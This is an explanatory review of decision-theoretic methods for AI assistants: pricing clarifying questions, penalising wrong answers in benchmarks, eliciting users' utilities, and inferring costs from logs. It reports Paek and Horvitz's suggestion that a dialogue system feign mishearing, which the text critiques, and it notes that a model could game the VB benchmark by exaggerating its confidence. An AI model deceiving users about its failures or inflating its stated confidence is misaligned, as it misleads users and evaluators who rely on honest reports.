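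Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that using the same cost c for every question is a simplification. Paek and Horvitz had observed that the burden of repeated requests seems to accelerate. Suppose the first question costs 0.05, the next 0.10, the next 0.15 and so on. Nineteen questions then cost 9.5 in total and twenty cost 10.5, so a diagnosis worth 10 justifies at most 19 questions, compared with 200 at a constant cost of 0.05. The VoI rule can use a rising cost, but Dong and colleagues leave measuring how fast the burden rises to future research with users.

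### Charging more for bad questions

An agent that asks a customer to confirm their only order wastes more of their attention than one that asks which size they want. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, therefore charge for the quality of questions as well as their number. A language model rates each question's readability, r, from 0 to 20, and its value, v, from 0 to 10. A question has high value if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent cannot find it in the conversation or look it up. The attention cost of a session is a sum over its questions:

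A = Σ [1 + κ₁(1 − r/20) + κ₂(1 − v/10)]

Zhang and colleagues set both weights, κ₁ and κ₂, to 1, so each question costs between 1 and 3 units. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. An equally readable question with no value would cost 2.2.

They then define utility as U = R − λA, where R is the task reward, from 0 to 1. For illustration they set λ to 0.03, which means that one unit of attention offsets three points of reward on a scale of 0 to 100. They chose this value after running the evaluation. Since λ differs between users, they also report the break-even exchange rate, λ*, at which two policies have the same utility:

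λ* = (difference in reward) / (difference in attention cost)

Someone whose own λ is higher than λ* should prefer the policy that asks less.

The main experiment covered eight models and four customer-service domains, with another model playing the customer. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced attention cost by 73%, 52% and 36%, and the agents kept between 86% and 94% of their reward. However, some of that reward did not depend on asking questions, since agents that never asked earned 35.4 points out of 100. The limits preserved 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward that questions added. The table below gives the averages and the utilities, in points, calculated from them for three values of λ.

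| Policy | Reward | Attention cost | U at λ = 0.01 | U at λ = 0.03 | U at λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 35.4 | 0 | 35.4 | 35.4 | **35.4** |
| At most one question | 42.3 | 1.19 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 30.4 |
| At most two | 45.4 | 2.13 | 43.3 | **39.0** | 24.1 |
| At most three | 46.6 | 2.84 | 43.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| No limit | 49.4 | 4.42 | **45.0** | 36.1 | 5.2 |

Compared with no limit, a one-question limit loses 7.1 points and saves 3.23 units, so λ* is 0.071/3.23, or about 0.022. For the other two limits, λ* is about 0.018. The illustrative 0.03 is only slightly above both. A designer using 0.01 would have concluded from the same data that limits make users worse off, and one using 0.10 would have built an agent that never asks.

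The best limit also depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues compared the three limits with unlimited questions, GPT-6-Astra did best with a limit of three questions for every λ they tried from 0.01 to 0.05, while Grok-4.3 did best with a limit of one for every λ they tried from 0.02 to 0.10. A limit that suits one model may therefore not suit its replacement, even if the users are the same.

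The designer also has to decide what to penalize. The main analysis assigns no penalty to exchanges that a company's policy requires, such as identity checks, although the customer still has to deal with them. If each of these carries a penalty of one unit, the saving from a one-question limit falls from 73% to 38%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an agent that checks each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers. Under the same limits, it reduced attention cost by a further 13% but lost 0.8 points of reward. The two versions break even at a λ of about 0.032, so they are practically tied at λ = 0.03.

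Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptation of the VoI rule, and at equal attention cost it earned 4.6 points less than a simple limit on the number of questions. But this version asks whenever it expects the answer to raise the probability of its leading interpretation by more than 0.2686. That threshold is the average of seven values of λ, which measures a different quantity, and the calculation ignores how much is at stake. As they point out, the result does not show how the original rule would perform in its own setting.

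### What agreement with human judgements supports

To find out whether the attention cost matches people's impressions, Zhang and colleagues asked two professional annotators to compare pairs of conversations. In the 60 pairs where both conversations contained the same number of questions, the annotators picked the one with the higher attention cost as more tiring in 75% of their answers, excluding ties, against 50% by chance. Zhang and colleagues had fixed the weights beforehand, so they could not have adjusted the formula to fit the answers. This is good evidence that the formula captures something a simple count of questions misses.

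The annotators only said which conversation was more tiring, so the 75% agreement is not evidence for the particular weights. Doubling the burden assigned to every question would leave the agreement unchanged. The base burden of one unit per question also cancels out when both conversations have the same number of questions. The study therefore cannot show whether a pointless question is one and a half times or five times as burdensome as a good one.

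It also does not support weighting readability and value equally. The value ratings alone matched 73.6% of the annotators' answers, nearly as many as the full formula. The readability ratings alone matched 57.3%, which is not clearly better than chance. But the conversations differed much less in readability than in value, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of readability.

The 75% is not evidence about λ, because nobody asked the annotators how much task success they would give up for a less tiring conversation. Two people could agree about all 60 pairs and still prefer opposite policies in the table above if one had a λ of 0.01 and the other 0.10. The annotators were also reading transcripts rather than answering the questions themselves.

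### The price of a wrong answer

A chatbot can answer a factual question or reply "I don't know". Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is a utility table in which the loss l is zero, so guessing is always worthwhile. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target, t, and a matching penalty for wrong answers in each question.

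| | Model's answer would be right | Model's answer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | −t/(1 − t) |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Here g is 1 and l is t/(1 − t). Since l + g = 1/(1 − t), the threshold p* = l/(l + g) equals t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2), and a model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

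*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, also gives the rule in another form, where a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. These are the scores of 1, 0 and −3 with 3 added to each and the result divided by 4, so the two forms reward the same behaviour.

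Choosing t is harder. OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. The 2025 paper calls the ideal penalty impractical because it depends on the problem, the application and the users. It proposes stating the penalty openly and testing whether a model adjusts to it, even if the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. This works well in an exam, but people who ask a chatbot about a lift rarely say how much harm a mistake would do.

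Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. Their safeguard made each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers differed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

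### What evaluators have adopted since

Some evaluators now penalise wrong answers, but they have not agreed on how large the penalty should be. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions scored from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* explains that a refusal carries no penalty and that a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A wrong answer therefore cancels a right one, which implies a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. Kalai and colleagues consider this kind of score better than plain accuracy but not suitable for every use.

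The company's overall Intelligence Index uses yet another trade-off. Version 5.0 gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations (confident falsehoods), according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates products that search a collection of documents before answering. It sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 4, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. It does not tell the products about the penalty, so its results show how cautious the products are by default, and a product built for a different penalty would look badly designed. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists four widely used older benchmarks that still give no credit for abstaining.

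Other papers use the penalties outside benchmarks. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs into the instructions of models already in use. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the penalty t/(1 − t) as a reward in training, aiming to produce one model that can follow any confidence target. It reports that an earlier attempt failed and that other researchers doubt whether a single model has the capacity to suit every attitude to risk, so stating a value does not guarantee that a model will act on it.

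A small default can also fail to encourage the behaviour it was meant to reward. *VB* (2026), a benchmark about what is visible in images, asks models to label a statement true or false, or to abstain. A correct label scores the model's stated confidence, a wrong one scores 0 and abstaining scores 0.25. The paper explains the 0.25 by saying that withholding judgement can be better than guessing where safety matters. But abstaining never has the higher expected score. With only two labels, the likelier one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a model that picks it and reports its confidence honestly can expect at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Exaggerating its confidence would raise its expected score further.

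### The case for and against designer defaults

Designers have good reasons to choose the numbers themselves. They can build and test an agent before they have any users to ask. Their choices are also transparent, so anyone who disagrees with Zhang and colleagues about λ can recalculate the results with another value, as in the table above. Designers can also change c in the VoI rule without retraining the model, whereas a value learned in training is much harder to find or change.

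The main objection to values chosen by the designer is that people rarely question convenient round numbers. Few would agree that one correct diagnosis is worth ten animal guesses, but a utility of 10 in a list of settings attracts little attention. Scoring rules spread such choices widely because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, developers select data, designs and finished models by their benchmark scores. A penalty chosen for one test can therefore influence how readily a chatbot guesses when it talks to the public.

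Tang and colleagues recommend that researchers either commit to their weights before seeing the results or report each benefit and cost separately. They also treat permission as a fixed limit rather than a cost, because they think an agent should never take an action that the user hasn't authorised, however large the expected benefit.

A designer can use break-even rates to find which values need careful justification. When GPT-4.1 asked ten questions instead of five, its diagnostic accuracy rose from 51% to 78%, or one extra correct diagnosis for about 19 extra questions. Asking ten is therefore better if a correct diagnosis is worth more than 19 questions, and the choice is the same whether it is worth 50 or 200. In the animal game, going from ten questions to fifteen raised accuracy from 60% to 77%, or one extra correct guess for about 29 extra questions. The agent should stop at ten if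 a correct guess is worth 20 questions, but continue if it is worth 100. This decision depends on how much the players mind being asked, which the designer cannot work out from the test results.

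## Asking users for the values

The simplest way to find out how much people mind an interruption is to ask them. Elicitation is any procedure for obtaining utilities from people's answers or choices, and different procedures can give very different numbers. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites a study in which the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on how the researchers asked about it.

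### The standard gamble

The standard gamble follows directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An interviewer gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The user then compares getting an intermediate outcome for certain with taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. The interviewer varies q until the user finds the two options equally good. The gamble's expected utility is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, so the intermediate outcome also has a utility of q.

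In LookOut's case, the best outcome is welcome help and the worst is an unwanted window. To find the value of silence when the user doesn't want the calendar, the interviewer offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of welcome help and a 10% chance of an unwanted window. The user takes the gamble. The interviewer then varies the chance of welcome help. The user prefers silence at 60%, the gamble at 80% and silence at 70%, but can't decide at 75%, so silence has a utility of 0.75. If a second round of questions about missed help ends at 25%, missed help has a utility of 0.25. These are the values from the original table, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Four outcomes need only two rounds because the best and worst are fixed at 1 and 0.

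The gamble is partly about what the user will want, because silence is the right response only when the user doesn't want the calendar, and help is welcome only when they do. Someone who enjoys lunch invitations may therefore take the gamble for the sake of the lunch. This doesn't affect the threshold if they count the lunch in every answer, because it then adds the same constant to both outcomes in which they want the calendar. If they count it in some answers but not others, the threshold will be wrong.

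The method also takes a lot of explaining. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, an earlier version of the same study, put gambles about health to 65 economics students in Murcia. Each student took a practice question home and had to explain the answer before the first session, and the researchers went over the task again with anyone who seemed not to have understood it. They did the same before each of the four later sessions, which used other methods. Few people would go through this to set up a calendar assistant. (Health researchers often use a time trade-off instead, which asks about years of life rather than probabilities.)

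### Asking for the threshold

A designer can ask users for p* directly instead of the utilities: "How sure should LookOut be that you want the calendar before opening it for you?" The answer implies a ratio of l to g, just as LookOut's hand-set thresholds did.

Threshold questions are short, and they might also distort answers less than standard gambles do, although the evidence comes from gambles about health and money. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that people depart from expected utility mainly when one option is certain, as it is in a standard gamble. In the calendar question both options are uncertain, because opening the calendar may be welcome or unwelcome, and so may leaving it closed.

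High thresholds are hard to state precisely, and a small error in one can greatly change the implied ratio of l to g. Moving an answer from 50% to 55% raises the ratio from 1 to 1.2, but moving it from 90% to 95% raises it from 9 to 19. Either error hardly matters for LookOut's own decision, since it affects only messages whose probability falls within a five-point band. It matters a good deal if the designer reuses the ratio elsewhere, for instance to decide when a new kind of alert is worthwhile.

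The wording also draws attention to false alarms and away from missed help. A user who asks for 90% may not realise that LookOut will then do nothing for messages with an 85% chance of needing the calendar, even though most of them call for it. A more balanced question would be: "Suppose you get 100 messages like this one and want the calendar for 70 of them. Should LookOut open it for all of them or for none?" By varying the 70, the designer can find the threshold without asking the user to name a probability.

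### Rating a receptionist's replies

Most people find it easier to rate things than to think about probabilities. Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, used ratings in designing the Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype that handled front-desk requests at Microsoft, such as calling a shuttle. The system sometimes could not tell what a visitor wanted, so the researchers wanted to find out which replies would irritate people least. They asked 104 participants to imagine a receptionist who had not understood their request and to rate various replies on a Likert scale (a row of steps from one extreme to the other). Participants preferred "I'm sorry, can you repeat that?" to "I'm sorry, I need more information" (t = 9.86).

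A t value is the average difference divided by its standard error, so 9.86 means that chance almost certainly doesn't explain the preference. It doesn't measure how many points apart the ratings were. If every participant rated both replies, dividing 9.86 by the square root of 104 gives 0.97, so the average difference was about as large as the standard deviation of the differences. If those differences were normally distributed, roughly one person in six would still have preferred the request for more information.

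Paek and Horvitz suggest that people expect elaborating to take more effort than repeating. They infer that a system that has heard the words but can't work out what the visitor wants might do better to pretend it had trouble hearing, and they remark that being honest about the likely source of the failure may not always be best.

The ratings don't support this inference, because nobody rated a receptionist who was pretending to mishear. Participants presumably took "can you repeat that?" to mean that the receptionist had misheard. A system that feigns mishearing uses the same words in a different state of the world, which is a different joint outcome. Visitors who knew about the pretence might rate it much lower. A system that picks replies by their average rating will favour the replies that sound best to people who don't know why it chose them.

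A rating of one reply also leaves out what happens next. Suppose repeating a request takes the visitor 1 unit of effort and elaborating on it takes 1.5. If the system can't interpret the request, repetition may help only 30% of the time, while more information helps 75% of the time. If the system keeps asking until it succeeds, the expected effort is about 1/0.3 = 3.3 units when it asks the visitor to repeat and 1.5/0.75 = 2 units when it asks the visitor to elaborate. Asking for repetition would then make the conversation more tiring, even though people prefer it as a single reply.

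A designer using ratings could describe the whole outcome to participants, including the pretence and how the conversation ends. The designer could also rule out deception, as Tang and colleagues rule out actions that the user has not authorised. In the demonstration that Paek and Horvitz describe, the receptionist says "I may not have heard you properly" only after inferring that it probably failed to make out the words.

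### A slider for every intention and action

DeepListener, a later system from the same group, offered services aloud and listened for a spoken answer. Paek and Horvitz's setup tool asked users to rate each combination of a user's intention and the system's action. For each prompt, such as "Would you like to view the next email message?", the tool had a page for every possible intention, with a slider for every action the system could take. On the page for "Yes", a user might mark "Do it" as the best action and move the slider for asking them to repeat the answer far towards the undesirable end. The tool turned the slider positions into a utility function.

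One version of DeepListener distinguished five intentions and seven actions, so it needed 35 sliders for a single prompt. Only 29 of these numbers can affect its decisions, by the formula (n − 1)m − 1 for n actions and m intentions, but that is still a lot to ask of someone using it to read email. A separate screen lets users draw how their annoyance grows with repeated questions. In the example, the first three questions hardly bother the user, but annoyance then rises steeply.

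A single threshold question can put the separate pages on a common scale. Suppose a LookOut user fills in one page for when they want the calendar and another for when they don't. On the first page, doing nothing is at the bottom, asking is three quarters of the way up, and opening the calendar is at the top. On the second, opening the calendar is at the bottom, asking is two thirds of the way up, and doing nothing is at the top. The distance from bottom to top is g on the first page and l on the second.

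If the user also says that LookOut should be 50% sure before opening the calendar when it cannot ask, then g equals l. Compared with doing nothing, asking gains 3/4 of g when the user wants the calendar and loses 1/3 of l when they don't, so LookOut should ask when the probability that they want it is above (1/3)/(1/3 + 3/4), or 0.31. The same calculation for opening the calendar instead of asking gives 0.73, and both thresholds match the original table. If the user says 80% instead, l is four times g, and the same slider positions give thresholds of 0.64 and 0.91. These results assume that distances on a slider represent differences in utility, which users can only approximate by eye.

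### Putting a price on interruptions

Money offers a single scale for everything. In 2003, Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked users how many dollars they would pay to avoid a particular kind of disruption in a particular situation, and reported that people were comfortable answering. The expected cost of an interruption D is then

ECI(D) = Σ p(Iⱼ | E) · c(D, Iⱼ)

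where Iⱼ is a state of the user, such as a low, medium or high cost of interruption, E is what the computer can observe, and c is the dollar value for that interruption in that state. Suppose a user would pay $0.10, $0.50 and $2.00 to avoid a phone call in the three states, and the system gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The expected cost is $0.02 + $0.25 + $0.60 = $0.87, so the call should come through only if it is worth more than that to the user.

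To estimate the probabilities, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people at work while software recorded their typing, program use, calendars, nearby sounds and whether they were looking at the screen. The participants then watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. For each kind of interruption, they could give each level a dollar value or use a slider with a scale of their own. The two main participants each supplied five hours of data, which the software cut into two-second periods, 9,384 for one and 8,048 for the other. The researchers trained a model for each person on a random 85% of the periods and tested it on the rest.

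The models identified the level correctly 73% of the time for the first participant and 64% for the second. Always guessing the person's most common level would have been correct 53% and 37% of the time. These figures cover only the user's state, which is half of the formula, and nobody tested the dollar values. If the user in the example would really pay $4.00 rather than $2.00 to avoid a call at the busiest times, the expected cost is $1.47 instead of $0.87, and improving the model would not reveal the mistake.

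Even the accuracy figures probably overstate how well the models would predict on a new day. The first participant's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 periods, so a typical stretch at one level lasted about a minute and a half. A random split puts neighbouring periods from the same stretch into both the training and the test data, which makes prediction easier. Each participant's model also did worse on the other participant than always guessing the same level would have, with scores of 28% and 32%.

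*BusyBody*, a 2004 follow-up by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, simplified the questions. A small window appeared from time to time with the sound of a harp, and users clicked "Busy" or "Not Busy". If someone ignored the window while working at the computer or talking, the system recorded them as busy. Users could then assign a cost to interruptions in each state, and one participant chose one dollar when busy and nothing when free. The models identified the state correctly 70% to 87% of the time for the four participants, but again these figures don't measure whether a dollar was the right amount. The windows were themselves interruptions, and the participants found them somewhat annoying.

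BusyBody's designers also saw that dollar values might be unnecessary. A program built on it could assume a simple cost for each state and let users set a slider for how high the expected cost must be before it holds back an alert. They could then adjust the slider based on the alerts they get.

### What a dollar means to different people

The amount someone will pay to avoid an annoyance depends on how bad it is and on how much they would miss the money. In a 2003 review of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy estimated that when income is 10% higher, the value placed on avoiding a risk of death is 5% to 6% higher. If interruptions followed the same pattern, someone with four times the income would pay about twice as much to avoid an equally unpleasant one.

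For a single user and small sums, this doesn't change the threshold, because wealth scales g and l by the same factor. It becomes a problem when a designer averages the dollar values of several people or compares them with a benefit not measured in money.

Suppose one user would pay $0.20 to avoid an unwanted alert and $0.10 to avoid missing a useful one, for a threshold of 0.67. A second user has opposite but equally strong tastes, and is rich enough to pay twice as much for everything. That user would pay $0.20 to avoid the unwanted alert and $0.40 to avoid missing the useful one, for a threshold of 0.33. Adding up the dollars gives l = $0.40 and g = $0.50, for a shared threshold of 0.44. The threshold would be 0.50 if both people's feelings counted equally, so adding dollars gives the richer user more weight even though nobody decided that it should.

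### Distorted probabilities

All the methods that involve chance assume that people treat a probability of 75% as 75%. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1992 by asking 25 graduate students to compare gambles with guaranteed sums of money. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, almost three times its average payout, and a 95% chance at only $78. People gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones, a pattern called probability weighting. It is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. The theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

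Bleichrodt and colleagues show how such distortions can affect utilities. They asked 65 students to value a state of health with some problems in walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. They put the question in five ways, at least a week apart. The table gives the utilities for a period of 24 years, calculated from the median answers on the assumption that each year is worth the same.

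| What the students compared | What they adjusted | Median answer | Implied utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years in the state for certain, or a gamble between 24 healthy years and death | Chance of the healthy years (standard gamble) | 68% | 0.68 |
| Years in the state for certain, or that same gamble | Years in the state | 27 | 0.60 |
| 24 years in the state for certain, or a gamble with the same chance of healthy years | Healthy years | 28 | 0.79 |
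| A 35% chance of 24 years in the state, or a chance of 24 healthy years | Chance of the healthy years | 17% | 0.49 |
| A 35% chance of 24 years in the state, or a 35% chance of healthy years | Healthy years | 11 | 0.46 |

A consistent person would have answered 24 in the second and third rows, because those questions reused each student's own answer to the first. The two methods that compare one gamble with another give roughly the same results, and the researchers conclude that comparisons with a guaranteed outcome make utilities too high.

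If the same holds for LookOut, the standard gamble will overrate both silence and missed help. Overrating silence raises l, and overrating missed help lowers g. Both errors raise the threshold, so the assistant will help less often than the user would like.

### Choosing one thing and pricing another

People can also reverse their preferences when the form of the question changes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payout. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. When choosing between the bets, people often took the safer one. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often put a higher price on the riskier one. Of the 173 participants in the first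 experiment, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away in 1979, but found that it persisted when people played for real money.

A common explanation is that people give more weight to whatever resembles the answer they have to give. A price is in dollars, so people asked for one give more weight to the $16. Bleichrodt and colleagues call this effect scale compatibility. An assistant's users might do the same. Someone might choose an assistant that reliably saves a few seconds over one that occasionally saves an hour, but name a higher price for the second. A designer who relied on those prices would then build the second assistant, even though this user would choose the first.

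### Correcting the answers

If the distortions are regular enough, a designer can try to undo them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker propose using prospect theory to interpret people's answers and expected utility to make the decisions in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). They prefer to remove biases by discussing them with the person, and offer correction formulas for cases where that isn't possible.

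In a standard gamble, the user seems to treat the certain outcome as a starting point, so the best outcome is a gain and the worst a loss. Let u be the utility of the certain outcome. The gain is 1 − u and the loss is u. When the user finds the options equally good at probability q,

w⁺(q) · (1 − u) = λ · w⁻(1 − q) · u

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights that people give to the probabilities of gains and losses, and λ is how much more strongly they feel losses. Solving for u gives

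u = w⁺(q) / [w⁺(q) + λ · w⁻(1 − q)]

Without distortion, the weights equal the probabilities and λ is 1, so u = q as before. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 and described both weights with the curve

w(q) = q^γ / [q^γ + (1 − q)^γ]^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

For the LookOut user who answered 75% for silence, the weights are w⁺(0.75) = 0.57 and w⁻(0.25) = 0.29. The corrected utility is 0.57/(0.57 + 2.25 × 0.29), or about 0.46 instead of 0.75. The answer of 25% for missed help becomes 0.17. With these corrected utilities, l is 0.46 and g is 0.83, so the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.36, which changes LookOut's behaviour for every message with a probability between those two values.

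In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the standard gamble and the method in which people adjust the certain outcome, but it worked less well across the wider set of methods in the table above. Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the five methods in pairs for two states of health and three periods, making 60 comparisons. Under plain expected utility, 44 of these showed a significant difference, and with Tversky and Kahneman's values, 33 did. The number dropped to 15 when the researchers chose the values that brought the students' own answers closest together, but a drop was to be expected because those values were fitted to the same answers they were meant to reconcile.

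Researchers also disagree about the theory behind the formulas. Harrison and Swarthout conclude in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that the current version of prospect theory explained their experimental data far too poorly to be taken seriously. By contrast, *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2023) reports that loss aversion persists when the stakes are small, as they are with an unwanted window.

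Individuals also differ widely in how they weight probabilities and losses, so the published medians suit a table for the average user better than one for a particular person. The correction also treats loss aversion as a mistake. Someone who gives up a quiet screen for a chance of help, and gets an unwanted window, may really feel the loss more than twice as strongly as an equal gain. If so, the uncorrected answer was closer to the truth, and a designer who corrects it will interrupt that person too often.

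### Whether there is a value to find

Lichtenstein and Slovic came to doubt the assumption behind corrections, that people have a true utility which the questions distort. In their view, people have settled values for a few familiar things and construct most other preferences when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. A request for a price draws attention to money and a choice between bets draws attention to the odds, so neither answer is a distorted report of an existing preference. Bleichrodt and colleagues mention a related proposal that people give more weight to the most prominent feature when a task seems to be about telling options apart than when it seems to be about making them equal.

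This view fits LookOut's outcomes better than it fits, say, chronic pain, because nobody has a long-held opinion about the value of a calendar window relative to a missed appointment. The answers still aren't arbitrary. Nearly everyone will prefer welcome help to an unwanted window, however the designer asks, and the students in Murcia all gave answers that ranked the milder state of health above the worse one. The exchange rates between outcomes are much less settled. Asking the same question again later shows whether an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still depend on the wording.

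If preferences are constructed, the designer should help people construct them well by asking questions close to the decision at hand. For the user whose gambles give a threshold of 0.50 before correction and 0.36 after it, the designer can ask a more direct question instead of trusting either formula. The designer can describe 100 messages, 43 of which call for the calendar, and ask whether the user would prefer that LookOut always open it, which means 57 unwanted windows, or never open it, which means 43 missed chances to help. The answer will also depend on how the question is worded, but it concerns a choice that LookOut has to make.

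## Inferring the values from what users do

Closing LookOut's calendar window is a real choice, which designers can observe without asking the user a question. Software can log thousands of such choices, along with the appointments that people accept, undo or correct. To infer utilities from them, a designer has to know what the user was choosing between.

### What each action reveals

A user who changes the time on a draft appointment instead of deleting it shows that they would rather correct the draft than start again. A user who undoes an appointment shows that they would rather take the trouble to remove it than keep it. A user who leaves a wrong appointment in place may not mind it enough to remove it, or may not have noticed it.

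The designer needs l, the difference in value between an unwanted window and no window, but dismissals provide little evidence about it. By the time the user clicks, the window is already open, and the only choice left is whether to close it. A furious user and one who hardly cares will both close it. The click is still evidence about p, because it suggests that the user didn't want the calendar.

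Turning the feature off is better evidence about l. Suppose a user leaves automatic opening on while 80% of the windows are welcome and turns it off when the share drops to 60%. The user's threshold is then between 60% and 80%, so l is between 1.5 and 4 times g. However, a user who dismisses windows every day might turn the feature off only once a year.

### Fitting utilities to dismissals

People don't always choose the same way in the same situation, so a model of their choices has to allow for some randomness. The logit choice model, which the economist Daniel McFadden made a standard tool in the 1970s, assumes that the chance of choosing x over y depends on the difference between their utilities:

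P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(x) − u(y)])

If the utilities are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 raises it to 73% and a difference of 2 to 88%. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in terms of the odds:

u(x) − u(y) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Suppose LookOut drafts an appointment for each of 40 messages that need one. The user can either check and accept a draft or dismiss it and type the appointment by hand. Half the drafts would save 10 seconds of typing, and the other half 30 seconds.

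| Typing saved | Accepted | Dismissed | ln(accepted/dismissed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | 15 | −1.10 |
| 30 seconds | 15 | 5 | 1.10 |

If each draft in a row has the same chance P of being accepted, the share accepted is the value of P that makes the observed clicks most likely. The last column is therefore the best estimate of u(accept) − u(dismiss). Assume that this difference equals b·t − k, where t is the number of seconds saved, b is the value of one second and k is the burden of checking a draft. Going from 10 to 30 seconds raises the difference by 2.20, so b is 2.20/20 = 0.11, and k is then 2.20. The time saved makes up for the burden of checking at k/b = 20 seconds, so this user finds checking a draft about as bothersome as 20 seconds of typing. The model predicts a 90% chance that the user will accept a draft that saves 40 seconds.

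The estimate is rough because it is based on so few clicks. If the user had accepted seven of the short drafts instead of five, the break-even point would be about 17 seconds. If the 40 offers had gone to several people with different tastes, the 20-second estimate might not be accurate for any of them.

The size of the fitted utilities also depends on how randomly the user clicks. A more careless user might accept 8 of the short drafts and 12 of the long ones. Then b would be 0.04 instead of 0.11, as if this user cared less about saving time, but the break-even point would still be 20 seconds. Exchange rates within one person's choices are therefore safer to use than the fitted utilities.

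The example also assumes that every message calls for an appointment, which avoids the problem of separating values from probabilities.

### Counting syllables

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, used logged conversations with a conference-room booking system to estimate the relative harm of misunderstanding a caller and of wrongly rejecting what the caller said. They then set a separate rejection threshold for each stage of the conversation.

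In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) measured costs in syllables. The data came from 2,007 utterances that sixteen people spoke to HIGGINS, a system that guided pedestrians through a virtual city by asking what they could see. When HIGGINS detected the word "mailbox", possibly in error, it could accept the word, repeat it in passing ("Ok, a mailbox, can you see a tree?"), ask about it ("A mailbox?") or reject it ("What did you say?"). In these data, the total number of syllables spoken by user and system was the best predictor of users' satisfaction, accounting for 62% of its variation.

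A mailbox is a useful landmark because it rules out 78% of the places where the user might be. Skantze's estimates imply that replacing the lost information takes about 56 syllables if the system rejects the word when it was right. Accepting it when it was wrong adds about 76, since the system may have to locate the user all over again. Asking takes about 22 syllables if the word was right, mostly because users failed to confirm a correct guess a third of the time, and 4 if it was wrong. If p is the probability that the system heard correctly, rejecting and asking are equally good when

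56p = 22p + 4(1 − p)

which gives a p of about 0.11. The table shows all the thresholds that follow from the estimates for three phrases.

| Phrase heard | Reject | Ask | Repeat in passing | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see a mailbox" | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| "I can see a two storey building" | below 0.71 | never | never | above 0.71 |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.96 | never | above 0.96 |

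Two-storey buildings are so common that asking about one takes more effort than it saves. A wrong destination wastes about 262 syllables, so the system should nearly always check the destination.

These numbers required no user ratings, but they depend on the system that produced the log. When HIGGINS repeated a wrong word in passing, users failed to correct it 82% of the time, often because they didn't realise what the repetition was for. A clearer tone of voice might have changed that figure, and therefore the thresholds. Skantze points out that using the new thresholds would change the data, so a designer would have to estimate the costs again after each revision. Measuring costs in syllables also leaves out embarrassment, irritation and anything else that doesn't lengthen the conversation.

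### Learning when to step in

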